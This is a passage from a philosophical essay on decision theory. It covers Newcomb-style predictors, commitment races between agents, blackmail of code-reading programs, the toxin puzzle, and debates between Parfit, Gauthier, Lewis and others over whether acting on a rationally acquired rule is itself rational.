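A program that tries every possible proof in order of length may be unable to find a useful one in time. Suppose N has no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Any proof about this predictor then has to include N written out in full. If N is about a billion, that takes 30 binary digits, and there are more than a billion strings of that length, so the program would use up its N steps before it reached the first proof that could help it. If N is enormous but has a short description, a program that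 keeps track of its own running time can find the proof and stop early enough. Otherwise, careful reasoning takes too long, and the simple rule succeeds merely because it is quick.

Soares suggests that an agent can make a decision simple enough for others to predict while still comparing her options. He distinguishes the whole person from the small part of her that settles a particular decision. A predictor who could never forecast what she will draw on a whiteboard may easily forecast whether she will take one box. Her mood and recent thoughts can influence the drawing, but she can keep them out of the choice about the boxes by reducing it to a simple, abstract problem that contains only a predictor, two boxes and the payoffs. Somebody who knows little about her can then solve the same problem and arrive at her answer.

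So an agent who could simulate the predictor might do better to decide quickly without running the simulation, or to run it and ignore the result, provided the predictor can tell that she will. Participants in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* disagree about whether an agent who does well in this problem must do badly in others. One suspects that she must. Another replies that she could first work out which kind of problem she faces and then pick the method that suits it. But the predictor must be able to follow that reasoning too. If she needs more than N steps to classify the problem, the limited predictor will stop simulating her before she has picked a method.

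A third participant imagines that the problem repeats and the predictor learns from the agent's earlier choices. The predictor can then extrapolate from her record without following her reasoning. If she takes one box every time, she will eventually find the opaque box full, however complicated her reasons are. In a single encounter, the predictor has only her reasoning to rely on.

### When both players write 9

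So far, the player with the simple rule has faced an opponent who adjusts, but if two players both follow it and write 9, their numbers add up to 18 and they get nothing. How often this happens depends on how many people use the rule.

The following figures are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose that a large number of people meet in random pairs to play the number game. Some always write 9. The others are responders, who foresee a 9 and write 1. When two responders meet, assume that they manage to settle on 5 each. (If each simply tried to simulate the other, who was simulating her in turn, neither would ever finish.)

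| | Meets someone who writes 9 | Meets a responder |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes 9 | $0 | $9 |
| Responds | $1 | $5 |

Let x be the share of people who always write 9. On average,

writing 9 earns 9 × (1 − x)

responding earns 1 × x + 5 × (1 − x) = 5 − 4x

The two are equal when 9 − 9x = 5 − 4x, so x is 0.8. Below 80%, a responder would gain by adopting the rule, and above 80%, a person who writes 9 would gain by dropping it. If people copy whatever has been earning more, the share settles at 80%. Everybody then earns an average of $1.80 a game, compared with $5 if nobody had adopted the rule, because in 64% of games both people write 9 and forfeit the $10.

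If the stubborn players always write some number d between 5 and 10, the same calculation shows that they lose their advantage when their share reaches (d − 5)/5. If they always write 6, that share is 20%, and everyone then earns $4.80 on average. The higher d is, the further the rule can spread before it loses its advantage, and the less everyone earns at that point.

Another simple rule, always writing 5, can protect people against someone who always writes 9. Suppose that a share y of the population always writes 5, while everyone else responds. A newcomer who always writes 9 gets nothing from the first group and $9 from the second, an average of $9 × (1 − y). If y is above 4/9, or about 44%, that is less than the $5 she could have had by responding. Those who always write 5 get nothing from a person who writes 9, so they lose the $1 a responder would have got. Their average loss is small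 while people who write 9 are rare.

### Commitment races

In the number game, the human never has to wonder whether the program has already committed to 9. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo considers what happens when both sides can commit and both know the advantage of committing first. His argument concerns agents who choose their acts only by the expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others whenever she expects them to give in and not retaliate. She will also give in to a credible threat, even an unprovoked one, unless she has a reputation to protect. Each agent therefore wants to commit before she learns that the other has.

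In Chicken, the classic way to commit is to throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Whoever does it first wins, but "first" depends on how much each driver knew about the other when committing, not on clock time. A driver who threw out her wheel an hour ago gains nothing if her opponent has not noticed when he throws out his. An agent can therefore protect herself by committing before she finds out what the other side has done, or even before she thinks about what it is likely to do.

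Committing early is also dangerous, because the agent knows little when it commits. Both drivers in a game of Chicken may throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Kokotajlo adds a case in which neither side means to be aggressive. Two artificial agents each resolve to punish anyone who tries to bully them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet, their commitments lock them into a war that neither wanted.

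An illustrative example shows how two reasonable standards can conflict. Ann and Ben can share $100 if they agree how to divide it, and otherwise they get nothing. Ann has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution is the division that maximizes the product of their gains, which is $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain. That is $50 for Ann and $100 for Ben, so Ann gets $33.33 and Ben gets $66.67. Either standard works if both adopt it, but if Ann has bound herself to the Nash solution and Ben to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, their demands total $116.67 and both get nothing.

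Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee this and commit to something better. He replies that they do have a reason to think longer before doing anything drastic, but the advantage of committing early pushes them to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. They may then be less wise when they commit than the people who are now worrying about them. To the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, he replies that people are bad at binding themselves, while an artificial agent could do it by altering its code, and could more easily prove to others that it had. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she could not make the threat binding.

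Kokotajlo doesn't claim such disasters are likely, and he isn't certain the problem is a big one. His argument applies most directly to agents who care only about consequences. People who resent bullying, and will fight over a few dollars to stop it, are poor targets for somebody who has committed to demanding nine-tenths of everything.

### Policies, delays and conditions

One reply is that a rational agent does not need to race, because she can always act as she would have committed herself to act. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a blackmailer who has read the code of a wealthy program and can predict it perfectly. He can release a virus that will cost them both at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is sure that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since $100 million is less than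 $150 million. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus, which he would not do if the program were going to refuse.

The program can get this result by choosing a policy, which here means a plan for what to do if a virus appears and what to do if none does. The best policy is to refuse if a virus appears, because a program with that policy loses nothing. The program then follows the policy even if it sees a virus. Decision theories that work this way are called "updateless" because the agent does not revise its choice of policy in light of what it observes. Functional decision theory, a later, related theory, also lets an agent refuse such threats.

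The number game is awkward for this reply because the program that writes 1 there already follows an updateless theory. It ignores its observations when it chooses a policy, but it still uses what it can calculate, including that the human will write 9. A fully updateless program would have to choose its policy without that result too. According to *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, commitment races extend to the order in which agents reach their conclusions, and nobody has found a clear way to deal with this. Kokotajlo counts becoming updateless as a move in the race, since it amounts to making many commitments at once.

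Suppose, however, that the program could do it, and had to choose a policy for the number game before simulating anybody. A share s of the humans it will meet write 9 whatever its policy is. The rest know its policy and write whatever pays best against it. If its policy is to respond, they all write 9 and it gets $1 every time. If its policy is always to write 5, it gets nothing from the first group and $5 from the second, which makes

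5 × (1 − s)

on average. This is better than $1 if s is below 0.8. The right policy therefore depends on what people are like, and the program has to choose it before it has met any of them. If it guesses that s is 0.5 and the truth is 0.9, its firmness earns it 50 cents a game where giving way would have earned a dollar.

The program would do better to learn s before committing. Suppose s is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the program immediately commits to writing 5, it earns $4.50 when s is 0.1 and $0.50 when s is 0.9, or $2.50 on average. If it learns s first, it can write 5 when s is 0.1 and respond when s is 0.9, earning $4.50 or $1, or $2.75 on average. But if it also learns what each human has written and adjusts to that, the humans will all write 9 and it will earn only $1.

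This suggests that an agent can study bargaining and people in general for as long as she likes, but put off thinking in detail about what a particular opponent has committed to until she has made her own commitment. She then commits with better information, without having given that opponent anything to exploit. This is only a partial remedy, because if people can foresee that she will give way when enough of them are stubborn, they gain as a group by being stubborn. She also has to decide what counts as general knowledge and what counts as particular knowledge before she has much of either.

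Commitments can have conditions, too. Instead of always giving way to a 9 or never doing so, the program could write 1 half of the time and 9 the other half, at random. Someone who writes 9 would then get $4.50 on average, which is less than the $5 available for writing 5. The program would average 50 cents against those who write 9 anyway, so over the whole population it would earn

0.5 × s + 5 × (1 − s) = 5 − 4.5s

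This is more than it earns by always writing 5, and more than the responder's $1 as long as s is below about 0.89. In the same way, Ann could accept Ben's demand for $66.67 slightly less than three-quarters of the time. Ben would then expect just under $50 from insisting, so he would do better to accept an equal split. If he insisted anyway because he sincerely thought his standard was the fair one, they would fail to agree about a quarter of the time instead of always.

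Conditions like these deter only people who take them into account. Someone who committed to writing 9 before learning anything about the program will not write 5 because of them. She may even have refused to look at the program for fear that she would then have to adjust. Conditional commitments reduce the losses from a collision, but she still has a motive to commit early whenever she expects most of her opponents to give way.

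### Can a predictor foresee the switch?

An agent adopts a simple rule for reasons, and a predictor may be able to foresee both those reasons and the switch. Soares and Fallenstein examine this in a variant they call retro blackmail, in which the blackmailer has the program's original code, from before it made any changes to itself. After he obtains the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the program has a chance to modify itself so that it will always refuse to pay. The blackmailer knows this and allows for it in his forecast.

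A program that follows CDT turns the opportunity down. The blackmailer's forecast is based on the original code, so no change the program makes now can affect it. If he expects the program to refuse, no virus will appear and the modification is unnecessary. If he expects it to pay, the virus is coming, and the modification will turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. The modification therefore never helps and may cost $50 million. This is the two-boxer's dominance argument, applied to adopting a rule instead of choosing an act. The blackmailer can follow the argument too, so he releases the virus and collects his money. If the program were certain that he expected it to pay, it would even be willing to spend $49 million to stop someone else from making the modification.

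In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows CDT can bind herself before the predictor examines her. The program can't do this, because the blackmailer examines the code as it was at the start. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT would rule out the modification even if the program considered it before the blackmailer got the code. By CDT's standards, an agent should switch to a procedure that does well in every such problem that begins after the switch but still does badly in those that began before it.

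This seems to start a regress. If the predictor can foresee whether the agent will adopt a rule, perhaps she should change how she chooses rules. But he can foresee that too, so perhaps she should change how she chooses ways of choosing rules. Going up a level doesn't help a follower of CDT, because each of these choices comes after the original code and can't affect the forecast. The dominance argument therefore applies to every one of them.

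An agent can refuse without climbing through infinitely many levels of deliberation. A program with ten layers of deliberation still performs only one act, and that act is all the blackmailer needs to forecast. The agent only needs to take into account, at one point in her deliberation, that the forecast will match whatever she concludes there. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that does this. The program lists the possible results from best to worst: no blackmail, paying $100 million, and losing $150 million. Starting with the best, it looks for a proof that one of its policies leads to that result. It finds no such proof for paying, but it finds one for refusing, because the blackmailer forecasts by running the same procedure and will leave the program alone if the answer is "refuse". So the program refuses, without first having to modify itself.

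They don't regard this procedure as a finished theory. It needs an unlimited ability to tell whether a proof exists, it has trouble when the results are uncertain, and it can go badly wrong when applied to a program so simple that it can only do one fixed thing. If one can prove that such a program will not choose an option, any statement about what would happen if it did follows trivially, including that the result would be wonderful.

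In the number game, the regress takes another form. The human writes 9 because the program will respond with 1. The program's designer can anticipate this and have it write 9 whatever the human does. The human can anticipate that and write 1, or stick with 9 and hope that the designer has foreseen her stubbornness and relented. Thinking one step further than the opponent is no advantage, since the player who takes account of the other's number gets only a dollar. The regress stops when one side fixes a number and the other learns of it. It also stops if both fix 9 before learning anything, but then neither gets any money.

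The buyer who faces the seller's two boxes is safer, because the seller gains nothing by foreseeing his switch to "never buy" or any thought that leads him to it. A person could exploit the switch only by getting him to make it at the wrong time. For example, if the buyer stops weighing his options whenever he believes that a predictor has set the prices, a rival who knows that both boxes are full and wants one can stop him from buying just by persuading him that a predictor filled them.

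## The view that it is rational to acquire the rule but irrational to act on it

A blackmailer leaves a program alone if he knows it will refuse to pay, and Newcomb's predictor makes people rich if he expects them to take only one box. Many followers of CDT therefore accept that it is rational to acquire a rule of refusing to pay or of taking one box. They still think it is rational to pay the blackmailer or take both boxes when the time comes, because they see acquiring a rule and following it as separate acts that should each be judged by their own effects.

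Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, defends the view for threats of retaliation. If a country can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, and retaliating after an attack would merely cause further harm, Lewis holds that it is right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out. The philosopher David Gauthier had objected that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis answers that he is judging two different things, what the country does today and what it would do tomorrow. He adds that many threats raise no such puzzle, because retaliation might serve some purpose, such as protecting the country's reputation, or a machine might retaliate automatically and leave nobody a choice.

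### The timing argument

The two judgements can differ because acts at different times have different effects. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, advise an agent to ask what would happen if she performed each of the acts she is considering. Suppose the predictor examines her at noon and she chooses between one box and two in the evening.

If the predictor is right 90% of the time, binding herself in the morning to take one box is worth $799,000 to her, because it would probably cause him to fill the opaque box. By the afternoon, binding herself can no longer affect what is in that box, and it would lose her the $1,000 in the other one. If she had already bound herself that morning, she would pay up to $1,000 in the afternoon to be released. But if she could buy her release, binding herself would do her little good, because the predictor could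 foresee that she would buy it.

She may also be unsure whether he has examined her yet. If her credence is c that the examination is still to come, binding herself gains her, on average,

c × $799,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000

which is positive when c is above 0.00125, or one in 800. A follower of CDT should therefore bind herself even when she is almost sure that it is too late, but not when she is certain.

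Her aims stay the same all day, and she asks the same question about each act, but at noon she loses her influence over the contents of the box. Defenders of the view therefore see no inconsistency in her paying a fortune in the morning for a rule she would pay to get rid of in the afternoon. They explain the wealth of one-boxers the same way. In an example by the causal decision theorist James Joyce, the two-boxer Rachel wishes she had Irene's disposition, but she can say that she never had a chance at the million. Gibbard and Harper conclude that a good enough predictor can ensure that irrational people do well. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich*, prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, since their choice does not cause the prize.

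Lewis found that one-boxers don't have to accept this conclusion, though he had hoped to show that they must, whatever they thought rationality was. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational under EDT. If that choice were taking one box, then taking one box would be strong evidence of a million, so EDT would recommend it. The same goes for taking both. If neither choice were irrational under EDT, the opaque box would always be empty, and taking it alone would be irrational after all. Every possibility leads to a contradiction, so nobody can set up such a game with people who know its rules. A follower of EDT can therefore agree that the agent should bind herself in the morning but deny that one-boxing in the evening is irrational. The timing argument explains how both verdicts can follow from CDT, but it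 doesn't give a follower of EDT any reason to accept CDT.

### The armed robber

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a case that does not depend on the dispute about Newcomb's problem. An armed man breaks into Parfit's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If Parfit hands over the gold, the man may well kill the whole family, because any of them could give the police his license plate number. If Parfit refuses, the man may well kill one child to show that he is serious.

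Parfit remembers a book about threats by the economist Thomas Schelling and takes a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling about the room, telling the man that he loves his children and so the man should please kill them. When the man tortures him, Parfit says that it is agony and asks for more. Threats can no longer make Parfit open the safe, so the man can only run. The man also has less reason to kill Parfit, who now seems unlikely to write down the number of his car.

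On any plausible theory, it was rational for Parfit to take the drug. But his behaviour under its influence is irrational, and he may hurt himself or his children before the police arrive. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. It would also be irrational for him to come to his senses while the man is in the house. He uses the case to argue that it can be irrational to act on a motive even if it was rational to acquire that motive and would be irrational to lose it.

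In this case it would be irrational not to take the drug, and anyone who takes it goes on to act irrationally. One might object that a theory of rationality should not condemn someone whatever he does. Parfit accepts that no one in this case can avoid acting irrationally. Since every plausible theory has that result, he does not count it against any of them.

Kate, a writer in another of Parfit's examples, is more like a clear-headed agent looking at two boxes than the drugged man is, since he hardly chooses at all. Her strongest desire is that her books should be as good as possible. Her life is better for it, since her work would bore her if she cared less, but it also makes her work until she is exhausted and depressed, although nobody is forcing her and she could stop. She believes that it is irrational to do what is worse for oneself, so she thinks that these bouts of work are irrational.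 But she doesn't conclude that she is an irrational person, because she would be worse off without the desire that causes them.

An agent who had trained herself to be a one-boxer could say much the same as she left the $1,000 behind. However, Kate's desire keeps benefiting her while she works, whereas the disposition to take one box has done all the good it can by the time the agent acts on it. Parfit's two examples show that an act can be irrational even though the agent was right to acquire the disposition behind it. Holders of the view still need CDT to show that one-boxing itself is irrational.

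### Bombs and coconuts

Gauthier holds that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is best for the agent to have. Darwall (1986) calls the underlying idea the Inheritance Principle in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, because the act inherits its rationality from the disposition. Gauthier's main example is a person who keeps promises even when doing so leaves her worse off, and so gets into profitable agreements that others would not make with a less trustworthy partner.

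In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit replies with an example about threats. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide his dispositions from the other. One has a bomb and makes the other his slave by repeatedly threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who ignores every threat, since there is no point in threatening such a person. Then the bomb's owner momentarily forgets this and threatens to kill them both unless he gets a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, it is rational for the former slave to keep the coconut and die.

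Gauthier at one time accepted this result. He later added that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better, and the man no longer has such reason once the disposition is about to kill him. Parfit then changes the story so that the disposition saved the man's life some time ago, and a rescue party that has just landed on the beach will reach him in minutes. Acquiring the disposition has now been good for him on the whole, so even by the revised principle he should refuse to hand over the coconut.

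Gauthier could avoid this by requiring that the disposition still benefit the agent when he acts on it, but he would then lose much of his case for keeping promises. Trustworthiness helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but it may only burden them when they have to keep it. The same change would reverse the advice in Newcomb's problem. An agent who became a one-boxer before noon has reason to believe that this made her rich, so she should take one box if past benefits count. But if the disposition must still benefit her in the evening, she should take both.

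Gauthier also argued that, in the robber case, the drugged man's crazy acts convince the robber, so they benefit the man and are rational on any view. Parfit responds by supposing that the robber watched the man drink the drug and knows what it does, so nothing the man does afterwards is of any use. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. By Gauthier's principle this is still rational, because it results from a disposition that is good for him to have, and Parfit finds that very hard to believe.

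Gauthier also argues that people would be better off if they accepted his theory instead of the standard one, on which an act is rational if it maximises the agent's own expected benefit. Parfit answers that, on the standard theory, it is also rational to acquire useful dispositions, and that the two theories differ only about whether the resulting acts are rational. A belief can also be useful but false, as in Gauthier's own example of a demon who rewards people for holding false beliefs about rationality. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that Gauthier's argument fails whether or not the standard theory is true, because if it is true, Gauthier's conflicting theory is false, and if it is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs are rational to hold according to it.

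Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, thinks Gauthier can escape a dilemma of this kind. Gauthier's theory and the standard theory disagree only about some situations in which people respond to one another's choices. Choosing a policy to live by need not be such a situation, so the standard theory could be right about that choice even if Gauthier's is right overall. Dean grants that Gauthier must still show why it should matter that people who follow the standard theory do worse by its own measure.

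Gauthier objected to Lewis that a rational policy can't require irrational acts. Parfit answers that the policy doesn't require them. The former slave's disposition to ignore threats protects him, and actually ignoring one is an unwelcome side-effect of that disposition. Likewise, the one-boxer's million depends on what the predictor found at noon, and leaving the $1,000 in the evening adds nothing to it. This is true causally. But if the predictor is extremely accurate, hardly anybody will get the million without also leaving the $1,000, and somebody who thinks this correlation is what matters won't accept that the act is just a side-effect.

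Darwall traces the disagreement between Parfit and Gauthier to their different starting points. Parfit starts with an aim, such as that the agent's life should go as well as possible, and judges dispositions and acts separately by how well they serve it, so there is no reason to expect the two verdicts to agree. Gauthier starts with the idea of a fully rational person and asks what that person would do. Darwall sees a weakness in this, because Gauthier also relies on an aim, the agent's utility, to decide which dispositions such a person would have. It is hard to see why he may use that aim to judge her dispositions but not her acts.

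### The toxin puzzle

Parfit's characters take a drug, or simply manage to change what they are like. An agent who meets a predictor may have only her ability to make up her mind, and it is then unclear whether she can adopt a rule that she expects to abandon.

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), a billionaire offers to pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you would have to decide whether to drink.

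If your plan at midnight is to collect the million and then change your mind about drinking the toxin, you do not intend to drink it. You might therefore decide that you will drink it, since a million dollars is worth a day of illness. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will make no difference to that. You can already foresee, then, that you will have no reason to drink it.

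The contract forbids you to arrange a penalty for not drinking, such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't, or to have a hypnotist implant the intention. There is also no record of previous winners having drunk the toxin, which might have made drinking look like a sign of success, as one-boxing is. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, any more than they can believe whatever they like, because beliefs depend on evidence and intentions depend on reasons to do what one intends. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it.

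Suppose an agent believes that it is rational to acquire the rule "take one box" but irrational to act on it. She can't bind herself in the morning, so she tries to resolve to take one box. But she believes that taking both will be the rational choice in the evening. If she also expects to choose rationally, she expects to take both, and that expectation prevents her from really resolving to take one.

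She may not be certain that she will choose rationally. Let k be the probability that she sticks to her resolution, and let the predictor be right 90% of the time about what she finally does. The attempt is then worth an average of

k × $799,000

more than making no resolution. If she gives herself one chance in ten of sticking to it, that is $79,900, which is well worth some gritting of teeth, but far less than binding would bring. If the predictor only looked for the intention, as the billionaire's scanner does, she could keep the prize even if she later changed her mind, provided she had not planned to.

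Parfit thinks that people can sometimes become disposed to do what they believe is irrational, since the man with the drug knew it would make him irrational. Where the belief does prevent this, he suggests that they may have reason to change it. A follower of CDT might pay a hypnotist in the morning to convince her that one-boxing is rational. The hypnotist would also have to make her forget the visit, because she could hardly keep the belief if she remembered paying for it. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if, by its own standards, its followers should come to believe a different one. He denies that this is an objection to the theory, since it can be true even if people are better off not believing it.

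### Can a rational intention make the act rational?

Some philosophers solve the toxin puzzle by arguing that drinking the toxin would be rational. Mintoff, in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, begins with a smaller bribe, which he takes from Howard Sobel. Somebody will give you a nickel now if you intend to hand over a red pencil in five minutes, and you may keep the nickel whether or not you hand it over. Handing over the pencil would be a slight bother, and at first you have no reason to do it. Mintoff holds that a rational person could form this intention and take the nickel, but that a rational person doesn't intend to do irrational things. He concludes that, once she has the intention, handing over the pencil must have become rational.

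The example is persuasive partly because the stakes with the pencil are so low. A person might go through with her plan out of habit, or because changing it would also be a bother. It is much less obvious that she could form the intention if carrying it out meant a day of severe pain.

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects two arguments for drinking the toxin, one of which is that an intention is a promise to oneself and so creates an obligation to keep it. Levy replies that a promise to oneself for money creates no moral obligation. At most, the agent has a practical reason to serve her own interests, and by the afternoon, not drinking serves them better.

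In the other argument, Gauthier compares whole courses of action. Intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it brings a million dollars and a day of illness, which is better than neither intending nor drinking. Forming the intention and then not drinking would be better still, but nobody can plan to do that. Gauthier infers that drinking the toxin is rational because it is part of the best available course.

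Levy accepts the comparison but denies that it makes drinking rational. Gauthier calls the course rational because it has a better outcome than the alternative. By the same standard, drinking is irrational, because it has a worse outcome than not drinking. Levy finds nothing in Gauthier that justifies using one standard for the course and another for its parts. This puts the burden of proof on Gauthier, but it doesn't refute someone who thinks that a rational agent judges her acts only as parts of a plan. Levy also concludes that this way of winning the million fails. The intention would be rational to have, but it doesn't follow that a clear-headed agent can form it.

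MacIntosh argues that even if one accepts Gauthier's principle, it does not support acting on the disposition. In *Preference's Progress* (1991), he considers the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose that each can see how the other is disposed to choose. A disposition to cooperate with similarly disposed people may then lead the other person to cooperate. Once he has chosen, the disposition can have no further effect except to make its owner cooperate when she would gain by defecting. The best disposition for her to have is then one to defect, so if acts should follow the best disposition, she should defect. If she has made the earlier disposition irrevocable, it will cause her to cooperate, but MacIntosh denies that this makes cooperating rational.

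In *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), MacIntosh discusses Mark Vorobej's similar argument about deterrence, that it is best to be disposed to retaliate until an attack happens, and best not to be afterward. Dean objects to this style of argument because he thinks it perverse to say that the best policy for a situation becomes the wrong one merely because that situation arises. MacIntosh answers that, even if the agent foresaw everything that would happen, the disposition can no longer influence the other person.

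MacIntosh nevertheless thinks it can be rational both to threaten retaliation and to retaliate, because he believes the agent should change her preferences if having different ones would better satisfy her present ones. She should then act on the new preferences. A country that came to prefer retaliating after an attack could sincerely threaten to do so, and would be maximising in the ordinary way if it carried out the threat. Similarly, an agent who came to care more about taking one box than about $1,000 would take one box in the evening, and CDT would endorse her choice.

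If she can do this, she can switch to the rule in a way that makes both acquiring it and acting on it rational. Lewis considers a related suggestion in a note. He agrees that an agent who implants an intention in herself may also have to implant a desire that makes it rational to carry the intention out. But if this desire doesn't cohere with everything else she wants, he thinks that carrying out the intention is rational only in the minimal sense that it satisfies one desire, without serving her desires as a whole. MacIntosh and Lewis therefore disagree about how much authority a preference has if the agent acquired it only because it was useful to have. MacIntosh's proposal also requires an agent who can change her preferences when it suits her, and the toxin puzzle suggests that this may be hard.

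### When the agent has lost no control

The timing argument depends on the agent having some influence when she acquires the rule and losing it before she acts. In the seller's scheme with the 20-cent cancellation fee, the buyer never has that influence, because the seller fills the boxes on Sunday, before he decides anything. Yet on Monday, when he can pay to cancel the offer, a buyer who follows CDT expects to lose 25 cents on average by buying a box, and on Tuesday he expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying one.

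A defender of CDT can point out that something changes between the two days, since the buyer forecasts the purchase on Monday and chooses it on Tuesday. The defender might add that the case fits the general view. On Monday, the buyer would pay up to 25 cents to bind himself to "never buy" if he could, but on Tuesday he would think it irrational to follow that rule without being bound.

But binding helps the buyer for a different reason than it helps the agent in Newcomb's problem. In the morning, the agent pays to influence the predictor, and once the predictor has filled the boxes, binding would make her worse off. The robber, too, runs away because of what the drug has done to Parfit. The seller, however, has finished with the boxes by Monday, and their contents don't depend on whether the buyer binds himself. The buyer would be paying only to stop himself from doing something that he will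 consider profitable the next day.

Dean's objection is therefore harder to answer here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. By Tuesday, nothing has happened except that the offer the buyer expected has arrived. MacIntosh could say that the cooperative disposition had already influenced the other person, but "Never buy" has no such influence. Its whole benefit is that the buyer keeps his money on Tuesday, and he has yet to receive that benefit when, according to CDT, he should abandon the rule.

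The defender also cannot say, as Lewis did of the million, that the riches went to irrational people, because the seller gives nothing to those who refuse. They leave with what they brought, and the buyer could have done the same on both days. Schwarz's version of CDT avoids part of the difficulty because it does not recommend buying on Tuesday, but for the same reason it no longer implies that the buyer should break his rule. Someone who keeps the usual version can still insist, with Lewis, that Monday's act and Tuesday's act are different acts, and regard the 20 cents as the cost of being unable to bind oneself. But since the buyer never had control of the boxes, they need a better reason than his having lost it to persuade him that refusing on Tuesday would be irrational.

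## The view that keeping to the rule is itself rational

On Monday, the buyer would pay to be bound to "never buy". On Tuesday, if he follows CDT and isn't bound, he thinks it irrational to keep to that rule. Some philosophers avoid this conflict by arguing that an agent should first ask which disposition, plan or policy is best, and then do what it requires, even if another act now looks better. On such views, the buyer who walks away from the boxes acts rationally, and so does the agent who leaves $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem.

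Anyone who holds such a view must also say when the agent should make the assessment and what she may take into account. According to CDT, for example, a plan to take one box looks good before the predictor examines her and bad afterwards.

### Dispositions

Gauthier worked out his view for the Prisoner's Dilemma, as MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?* (1989). A straightforward maximiser does whatever best satisfies her preferences at the moment of choice, so she always defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she recognises as similarly disposed, when she can expect to benefit from dealing with them, and defects against everyone else. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other both cooperate and get their second-best of the four outcomes, whereas two straightforward maximisers get their third-best. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to have the constrained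 disposition and rational to act on it.

Constrained maximisation doesn't directly apply to the seller, because she isn't looking for someone to cooperate with. But Gauthier's broader principle, that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition to have, does apply. A buyer disposed to buy loses 25 cents on average, while one disposed to refuse loses nothing, so by this principle it is rational to refuse. Likewise, an agent whom the predictor has yet to examine does best to be disposed to take one box, so she should take one box when the time comes. If Parfit's case of the former slave who dies for a coconut is a counterexample at all, it is a counterexample to this broader principle.

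MacIntosh considers two things a constraining disposition could be. The first is a mechanism, like a compulsion implanted by hypnosis, that makes the agent cooperate whatever she prefers at the time. Other people can rely on her, but it is hard to see why her cooperation is voluntary or rational. The second is a new preference for cooperating with people like herself. With this preference she cooperates voluntarily, but she is maximising in the ordinary way and nothing constrains her. Gauthier wants her cooperation to be voluntary, rational and constrained, and MacIntosh thinks it is not all three on either reading.

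MacIntosh's dilemma, that an act either expresses the agent's preferences at the time or doesn't, is less convincing when applied to the buyer. A buyer may want only money and refuse the boxes because he thinks refusing is the way to keep it. His refusal then expresses his preferences. He disagrees with CDT about how to satisfy them, and the dilemma doesn't show that he is wrong.

Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* revises Gauthier's theory to assess dispositions from a "critical point" before the choice. If that point comes before the predictor's examination, the agent should take one box, and if it comes before the seller's forecast, the buyer should refuse. Fisher thinks that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either this theory or CDT. He would instead judge them by how well they serve the purposes for which people actually use the idea of rationality, and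 he thinks the disposition-based theory serves them better. That may depend on the purpose. A parent deciding what habits to teach a child wants to know which dispositions are beneficial, while somebody facing the two boxes may only want to know whether to take one or both.

### Plans, policies and a peppermint

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice asks the agent to assess whole plans when she makes them, and then to carry out the best one. This conflicts with separability, the condition that what an agent should do in a situation doesn't depend on which decisions she faced earlier or might have faced instead. Suppose two agents face the same boxes with the same beliefs and desires, but only one of them resolved that morning to take only the opaque box. Separability implies that they should choose alike, while on McClennen's view the agent who made the plan has a reason to take one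 box that the other lacks.

Resolution keeps an agent to her plan, but she still needs a way of ranking plans. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a theory, which they call policy-CDT, that ranks plans by CDT. Under policy-CDT, the buyer should follow on Tuesday the policy he would have committed to on Monday. He has four policies to choose from. He can pay 20 cents to cancel Tuesday's offer, or he can decline to pay and then buy the first box, the second box, or nothing. Whatever the boxes contain, buying nothing leaves him 20 cents better off than cancelling. He therefore never pays the fee, and the seller can no longer be certain of a profit.

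Policy-CDT does not rank buying nothing as the best of the four policies. The seller filled the boxes on Sunday, so on Monday, just as on Tuesday, the expected value under CDT of at least one of the purchases is 50 cents or more. A buyer who follows policy-CDT from Monday will therefore decline to cancel the offer and then buy a box. If the seller is right three times in four, the buyer loses 25 cents on average, more than the certain 20 cents he would have paid under ordinary CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that policy-CDT changes nothing when the seller makes the Adversarial Offer on its own, because a policy for a single decision is just an act.

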